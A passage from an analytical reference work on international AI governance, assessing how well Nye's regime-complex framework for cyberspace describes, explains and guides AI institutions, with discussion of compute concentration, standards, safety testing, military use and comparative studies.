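The same instrument can be both an anchor and a hook. The reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code is an anchor for tools that help companies identify and manage risks. It becomes a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. A company could then, in principle, use one set of disclosures for both. Participants suggested similar guides to show firms that complying with one of several frameworks, including the G7 code and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, largely satisfies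 the others.

Links of this kind are essential to a regime complex, so studying them would be more useful than another count. Participants warned that the draft's approach could lead to "anchor inflation", in which so many instruments count as foundational that the label stops being useful. They thought the OECD's principles and its definition of AI came closest to being a universal anchor, which agrees with what Schmitt found four years earlier. They also wanted the tools updated continuously and adapted to heavily regulated sectors such as health care and finance.

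Participants thought countries differed mostly in language and infrastructure and had similar goals. This is hard to reconcile with the two camps in Guey and colleagues' data. The difference may come from who took part in the discussion. Tanner and colleagues don't identify the speakers, and the forum that held the discussion had already recommended a distributed network over consolidation. People who work on making standards compatible probably also see more common ground than diplomats do.

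Even so, they disagreed about human rights. One participant argued that technical standards gain acceptance across borders because they are not political, and that including human rights in them would endanger that acceptance. Others replied that standards have to take account of human rights and constitutional law. This question, which also separates the two ends of Guey and colleagues' index, divided people who otherwise favoured cooperation.

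Some participants also said that small organisations and public bodies find it hardest to reconcile overlapping rules, and that civil society has trouble taking part in international standard-setting.

Development is the clearest example of a gap. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases makes closing the global AI divide a central goal, and most give it no weight, while six of the other seven do make it central. WAICO's founding therefore gives some support to the idea that institutions appear where existing ones do too little, though whether WAICO fills the gap depends on its resources.

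For other subjects, the approach of Mylius and colleagues at the MIT AI Risk Initiative looks promising. They match governance documents against lists of AI risks, types of actor and industry sectors. Because the list of risks exists independently of the documents, they can find risks that no rule mentions, which they would miss if they only compared the documents with one another. A subject with many documents can still lack effective rules, so the method will identify neglected subjects more reliably than subjects with weak rules.

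### What a count leaves out

A dataset of institutions usually gives each one a single entry. UNESCO's recommendation, which 193 countries adopted, then counts as much as a declaration by a handful of governments, and a voluntary code counts as much as the EU AI Act. The formalisation score addresses this only partly, because it records whether a body has a secretariat and a budget, but not how large the budget is or how strict the obligations are.

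Institutions also change after someone classifies them. Participants in the Brookings discussion gave the example of an AI safety institute that moves from watching for future risks to enforcing rules. Geith's data end in 2024, before the General Assembly created the UN panel and Dialogue and before China proposed WAICO, so a map that was accurate then would omit three of the bodies that governments now discuss most.

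Companies are even harder to place, because a list of members and mandates would not show their influence. Geith's paper on institutional design argues that firms have considerable influence over international organisations because they know more about the technology. Voluntary frameworks also depend on firms, since they work only if developers disclose what they know. Participants in the Brookings discussion cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a reminder of that dependence.

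Some of the most consequential government action on AI happens outside shared institutions. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the regime complex concept describes commercial AI reasonably well, where governance includes standards bodies, corporate ethics boards and the EU AI Act. For strategic AI, the paper points instead to American controls on semiconductor exports, China's campaign for self-sufficiency in chips, and rival military programmes. It calls these "opposed security architectures", which are not attempts to govern a common problem.

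The paper's distinction is too sharp, because governments discuss military AI in shared forums, including UN talks on autonomous weapons and a series of summits on responsible military use. A count of institutions would include these forums, which have produced little that is binding, but omit the chip controls, which directly affect which countries can train the most advanced models.

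## Does a frame used for cyberspace fit AI?

The concept of a regime complex describes AI governance reasonably well but is less useful for explaining it. Nye's advice to leave a loose arrangement alone is hard to apply to AI because it depended on features of cyberspace that AI mostly lacks. The four that matter here are a technical core that everyone gains from sharing, low barriers to entry, engineering bodies that write working standards, and issues separate enough for governments to cooperate on one while they disagree on another.

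### A core worth sharing

The domain name system was at the centre of Nye's cyberspace, and governments keep it because leaving would cut them off from much of the world. Milton Mueller's *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* is a history of how the United States gave up control of names and numbers. According to a Georgia Tech article on the book, this form of governance has largely shielded the internet from geopolitical pressure.

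AI does not depend on shared technical rules the way the internet does. Email works only if other people's computers follow the same rules, but a language model in Shanghai works just as well if one in California follows different rules. A government that ignores a common AI standard may lose some export sales, but its models will still run.

Countries benefit from sharing one list of domain names because the list becomes more useful as more of them use it. Advanced chips are probably the closest thing AI has to a resource that everyone needs, but they are scarce, and each country's purchases leave fewer for the rest. Nye saw a similar contrast inside cyberspace, where equipment is scarce but information networks bring increasing returns as they grow. Because advanced AI depends heavily on equipment, governments are tempted to keep that equipment from their rivals.

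A shared core could still develop. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* reports that a speaker at a 2025 workshop of the UN's Internet Governance Forum pointed to new protocols that would let AI systems from different makers work together. If people come to rely on AI agents that book travel or sign contracts across borders, those agents will need a common way to identify one another, and countries that don't adopt it will be at a disadvantage. But this core would cover only how AI systems communicate, not which models are safe, just as the domain name system doesn't determine what websites may publish.

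### Who owns the computers

Nye thought low barriers to entry explained why private actors controlled so much of cyberspace, and he described the internet as a network of thousands of independently owned networks. AI computing power has far fewer owners. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI tracks chip purchases, and its data miss some owners. Its *AI chip production* estimates that chips designed by Nvidia supply more than 60 per cent of total AI computing power.

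The leading developers use a smaller share of the world's AI computing power than the five owners hold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic got almost all of their computing power from the large cloud companies. Rules for the five owners would therefore cover more of the world's AI computing than rules for the five developers.

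Barriers are much lower for people who use or adapt a model that someone else has built. Choucri writes that lone inventors have almost unrestricted freedom to innovate as open models spread, and that AI is becoming more like a household appliance than critical infrastructure. Nye's picture of many small actors fits these users but not those who build the models. In the workshop transcript in IGF's *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), a speaker describes generative AI as a move from open protocols to centralised models that a handful of actors control.

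This concentration affects who governs. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's 2025 book, Chesterman (2026) points out that a few companies decide which advanced models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to keeping their digital laws in line with international law, but they only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Nye's map also included private firms, but their routing decisions were spread across many networks, whereas one company's decision to release a powerful model can affect people everywhere.

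In principle, concentration could make agreement easier. The United States has authority over the owners of most AI computing power and could regulate them without a treaty. But its policy has been unsteady. Chesterman recounts that in January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping and adapting the controls on chips.

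### What engineers can settle

The internet's engineers gained their authority gradually. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, describes how researchers published the basic internet protocols in 1974 and then developed them by circulating open drafts for comment. The US government paid for the early work, bought some of the first systems, and in 1995 handed its main network to private companies. By then the engineers' organisations were independent enough to refuse government requests. One of them, the IETF, once declined to alter its protocols so that the authorities could lawfully intercept messages.

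AI has standards bodies too, including the engineers' association IEEE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but their standards are harder to test. Two machines that use a network protocol either connect or don't, so engineers quickly learn whether it works, and a firm that ignores it can't connect with everyone else. Under a standard for managing AI risk, a company examines its systems and documents what it finds, but it can do this badly and still sell a product that runs.

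Vermeer adds that the internet's designers shared a culture of openness that rivals in AI may not share. Some internet principles may also not suit AI. At the IGF workshop, Renata Mielli of Brazil's internet steering committee thought that freedom and interoperability could apply to AI, but that net neutrality might not, because AI systems are never neutral. Another participant, Hadia Elminiawi, suggested that it might be more practical to require developers to open-source their safety guardrails than their whole models.

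### Issues that share the same chips

Nye's case for loose coupling assumed that governments could keep issues apart. In AI, many issues depend on the same equipment and even the same models. The chips that train a model for hospitals can also train one for an army, so an export control aimed at China's military also affects its universities and firms.

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a public dispute because Anthropic did not want the department to use its general-purpose model, Claude, for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. The dispute shows how one model can connect issues, since a company's terms for a commercial product became a question of defence policy. Chesterman thinks the episode suggests that the separate groups of experts on civilian and military AI will find their subjects harder to keep apart.

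Some issues are still fairly separate. Governments could agree on who is liable when a medical AI system makes a mistake without agreeing on anything about weapons. Rivals also seem able to discuss one AI issue while they fight over another. President Trump discussed cooperation on AI safety with China during a visit to Beijing in 2026, according to Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, a law firm's note to clients, although the United States was restricting China's access to chips. An agreement would be better evidence, however, because talks require little commitment.

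*High vs. Low AGI* predicts that this kind of coexistence will last, citing a 2020 study that found trade and energy links between the European Union and Russia had survived six years of political crisis. That precedent is weaker now, because European governments cut most of their purchases of Russian gas after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Issues stay loosely coupled only while governments choose to keep them apart, and control over chips gives the United States an easy way to link them.

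### Rating four AI issues

Nye's four dimensions can show how these differences affect particular issues. The ratings below are this reference's own illustration and do not come from Nye or any other published study. Nye gave no rule for his ratings, so these follow a simple one:

- Fabric is tight when states dominate, loose when private actors do, and otherwise mixed.
- Coherence depth is high for one compatible set of rules, medium for several sets with working links, and low where governments lack common terms or tests.
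- Breadth is high if most states accept the same norms, medium if several dozen do, and low if fewer do.
- Compliance concerns behaviour, and is "unknown" where the sources give no evidence of it.

| Issue | Fabric | Coherence depth | Breadth | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Mixed | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Safety testing of advanced models | Mixed | Low | Low | Unknown |
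| Military use | Tight | Low | Low | Low |
| Labelling of synthetic content | Mixed | Low | Low | Unknown |

For technical standards, *High vs. Low AGI* lists the IEEE, NIST's risk framework, the EU AI Act and companies' own ethics boards as overlapping sources of rules, so the fabric is mixed. Coherence depth is medium because the frameworks differ, but people are building guides that map one framework to another. The breadth rating has the weakest support because it relies on the 49 governments outside the G7 that joined a group backing the G7's code of conduct for developers, which is only loosely a technical standard.

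Compliance with the standards is unknown because the available studies mostly compare texts. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied the official vocabulary of AI policy in the European Union, the United States and China. They caution that such documents describe how governance should work, and that officials may act differently.

Safety testing rates low on coherence depth because governments have no common test. An American executive order of June 2026 required agencies to develop a classified benchmark to decide which models need attention, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Other governments cannot easily match their rules to a secret threshold. Breadth is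 also low because the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals and G7 members have discussed a scheme that would give only certain countries access to advanced models, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The fabric of testing is mixed, since the government runs the review and the developer decides whether to take part. Testing institutions have also been unstable. Several countries founded AI safety institutes after the 2023 Bletchley summit, but within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and "safety" had become "action" in the title of the summit series.

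The fabric is tight for military use because governments decide what their forces do, although Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests that suppliers want a say in those decisions. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons has met every year since 2017, and DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) lists its final session for September 2026. Coherence depth is low because, as Chesterman reports, the talks stalled over what counts as an autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" requires. Breadth is low because the states most able to deploy such weapons have generally been the least willing to accept even non-binding limits.

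The low rating for compliance is based on the moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons that a UN special rapporteur called for in 2013. Ukraine has since used such weapons against Russia, and many governments have quietly tolerated this. The rating is debatable because most governments never accepted the moratorium.

The evidence on labelling comes from Guo and Zhang's comparison, which scored terms by how strongly each one connects to other well-connected terms. "Labelling" and "identifiers" are among the top five in the Chinese texts but not in the European or American ones. The EU AI Act also contains labelling duties, but they are less central to it. Two separate sets of domestic rules do not amount to an international norm, so coherence depth and breadth are low. "Service provider" is also in the Chinese top five, which suggests a mixed fabric in which the state writes the rules and companies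 apply the labels.

None of the four issues resembles domain names, which Nye rated high on everything except state control. Safety testing is closest to espionage in his table. Some ratings would change if a different norm were chosen. The UN Charter and the laws of war apply to AI weapons as they do to any others, and rating those instead would give military use greater coherence and breadth. The ratings in Nye's row on war also depend on which norm is chosen.

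### Fit as a description

AI governance meets all the main definitions of a regime complex because its institutions overlap, some are linked, and none has authority over the rest. One objection is that almost any field with many institutions would qualify. The concept excludes fields governed by a single body and fields whose institutions are unconnected, but few subjects of international politics fit either description. Nye's broader version of the concept excludes even fewer fields.

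The objection is right that the label "regime complex" reveals little by itself. Guey and colleagues could call it the standard description of AI governance because using it requires few specific claims. The concept becomes more informative when researchers use it to compare subjects or to follow one subject over time. For instance, they learn more from finding that AI has no issue like domain names than from finding that it has a regime complex.

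*High vs. Low AGI* objects that the regime complex concept assumes a single subject, whereas commercial AI and state-run strategic AI are separate subjects. It explains the split with a theory from social psychology that people think concretely about those they deal with directly and abstractly about those who are distant. Regulators and engineers discussing a faulty product can usually find a compromise, but military planners must guess the intentions of rivals whose programmes they cannot see, so they tend to assume the worst. On this view, institutions for strategic AI lack the shared norms, openness and means of verification that a regime needs.

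The paper is right that secret weapons programmes are not regimes. Under Krasner's definition, a regime's members must share expectations, and two rival programmes may share none. But enemies sometimes build regimes on narrow subjects. Nye's 1987 article found several between the United States and the Soviet Union, and his 2014 paper mentions that Washington and Moscow had agreed to extend their hotline to cyber incidents before they fell out over Ukraine. The lack of rules for strategic AI may therefore reflect current relations rather than a permanent obstacle.

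The line between the two kinds of AI is also hard to draw in practice. Anthropic sells the same model to businesses and the military, and the American review of advanced models lets the government examine commercial products for their effects on security. The paper accepts that governments fight over where the line should be, citing the American chip controls of October 2022, which turned an ordinary trade into a security matter.

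In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) calls "AI" a loose label for new uses of computing. He argues that people who want to govern AI are really trying to govern a digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software that has been developing for decades, and that the problems they blame on AI all appeared earlier in the history of the internet and computing. He concludes that AI governance "is just digital governance". If he is right, Nye's frame already covers AI as part of the field Nye mapped, but a separate regime complex for AI would have an arbitrary boundary.

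Governments do not organise institutions by technology alone, although Mueller makes a good case that the technology is continuous. States have now created a UN scientific panel and a Chinese-led organisation specifically for AI, and a description of institutions has to include the subjects governments choose to organise them around. Ownership is also far more concentrated in AI than on the internet.

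### Fit as an explanation

The term "regime complex" describes an outcome but does not explain why governments produced it. Keohane and Victor attributed the climate regime complex to divergent interests, uncertainty and difficult linkages. The first two apply to AI with little adjustment. The United States and China both want the advantage that AI may bring, and neither knows what the technology will be able to do. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues point out in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that the computing power used for training had doubled about every six months since 2010, while laws change slowly.

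Linkages between issues were hard to build in climate policy, but in AI, chips already provide them. A government that controls chips could offer access to them in return for safety commitments, which would tend to bring institutions together. So far, the United States has mainly used its control of chips to hold rivals back.

This gives power a larger role than it had in Nye's account, where he found little support for the realist view that regimes depend on a dominant state. American companies own most of the computing power used for AI, and US export decisions affect which other countries can build advanced models. But realism fits only partly, because the United States has shown little interest in creating a general regime. American leaders may expect to gain more from staying ahead than from common rules, which is again an explanation based on interests.

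In a rival explanation, Guo and Zhang argue that institutional accounts, including regime complex theory, are only partly right because they assume that governments are regulating the same thing. To test this, they moved a 15-word window through official texts from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which terms appeared together more often than chance would predict. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together.

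| Texts | Term closest to "safety" | Strength | What the government regulates, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.52 | A product that needs certification |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | A system whose performance can be improved |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | Infrastructure that affects social order |

They conclude that governments can agree on "AI safety" and still be unable to coordinate, because the same words lead to different procedures. This would help explain why rivals sign the same summit declarations without producing compatible rules.

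The evidence is uneven, though. A word that appears once in a text falls within 15 windows, and "robustness" occurs in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, so the American result seems to depend on a single mention. By the same count, the Chinese result depends on about nine mentions of "stability". The European result is much firmer, since "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows. Guo and Zhang also note that they studied only three governments over a short period.

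Even if Guo and Zhang's finding holds, it is compatible with regime complex theory. In Raustiala and Victor's original case, trade and environment negotiators also defined their subject differently, which produced the conflict the theory was meant to describe. Guo and Zhang's work is most useful as an addition to the theory, because it suggests where AI rules will conflict. For example, a certificate that a product will not harm anyone's health would not satisfy an official worried about social stability.

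### Fit as advice

Writers on regime complexes sometimes move from saying that governance has many centres to saying that it should. Kerry and colleagues predict that networks will remain the only form of international cooperation able to keep up with AI, and recommend expanding them. Even if the prediction is correct, the recommendation could be wrong, since an arrangement can last because powerful states and companies benefit from its weakness. Chesterman similarly criticises Maas's treatment of regime complexity as "very glass-half full". He adds that Maas repeatedly writes about what "we" should do, although the states and companies with the power to do it may have little reason to.

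Some writers drift into approving of regime complexes, but the concept does not require it. Keohane and Victor rated the climate complex poorly on all six of their criteria, and Klein and Patrick used cyberspace as a warning. Nye was less careful when he wrote, as a general rule, that the flexibility of regime complexes makes up for their lack of coherence. The record in cyberspace since then gives this claim little support.

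RAND's comparison offers a better basis for advice, because it asks which features of a technology made a type of governance work. Vermeer compares four technologies:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
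| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The internet column describes the early network. It would look different for the cyberspace Nye described in 2014, which included Stuxnet and military cyber commands. The genetic engineering column describes the 1970s, when scientists paused some experiments until they agreed on safety rules.

Vermeer recommends different models for different kinds of AI. Governance led by private bodies, like the internet's, might suit AI that poses minimal risks. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear governance is a better guide. For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, he recommends the governance of genetic engineering as a model.

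The most advanced models now resemble nuclear technology more than the internet. They need large numbers of chips, which are physical objects with few owners, and worries about cyber attacks have led the US government to review such models before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, the model is a file that anyone can copy, like encryption software. Vermeer treats encryption as a warning. American export limits did not keep strong encryption from determined users, and they encouraged weaker versions whose flaws were still causing problems in 2023. Governments would probably have more success controlling chips than published models.

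This supports having several institutions, which is compatible with a regime complex, but not leaving them as they are. LaForge and colleagues want adaptable rules and an observatory with offices in several regions. They also want countries to pool money for shared computing centres, so that a few firms no longer control the main resource. Nye did not need to propose similar pooling, because nobody held a comparable share of the internet.

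In a later article, *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller examined five proposals for governing AI and found that they would require control over data, computing power, networks and software all at once. He prefers to regulate particular applications instead. This would work well for lending decisions or medical devices, where an existing regulator knows the field. It is less suited to a general-purpose model that can find security flaws in other people's software, since the danger exists before anyone has chosen an application. The Internet Governance Project, for which Mueller writes, accepts that this ability poses real risks but fears that reviews by security agencies will turn AI into a weapon of the state.

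The project also draws a lesson from its own work on cyberspace. It had promoted a neutral international organisation to identify who was behind cyber attacks. Knowing what to build proved easier than getting it built, because rival states would not commit to a body that might require them to share data or give up an advantage. An AI inspectorate would face the same resistance, as would any network that asked the leading states for more than voluntary reports.
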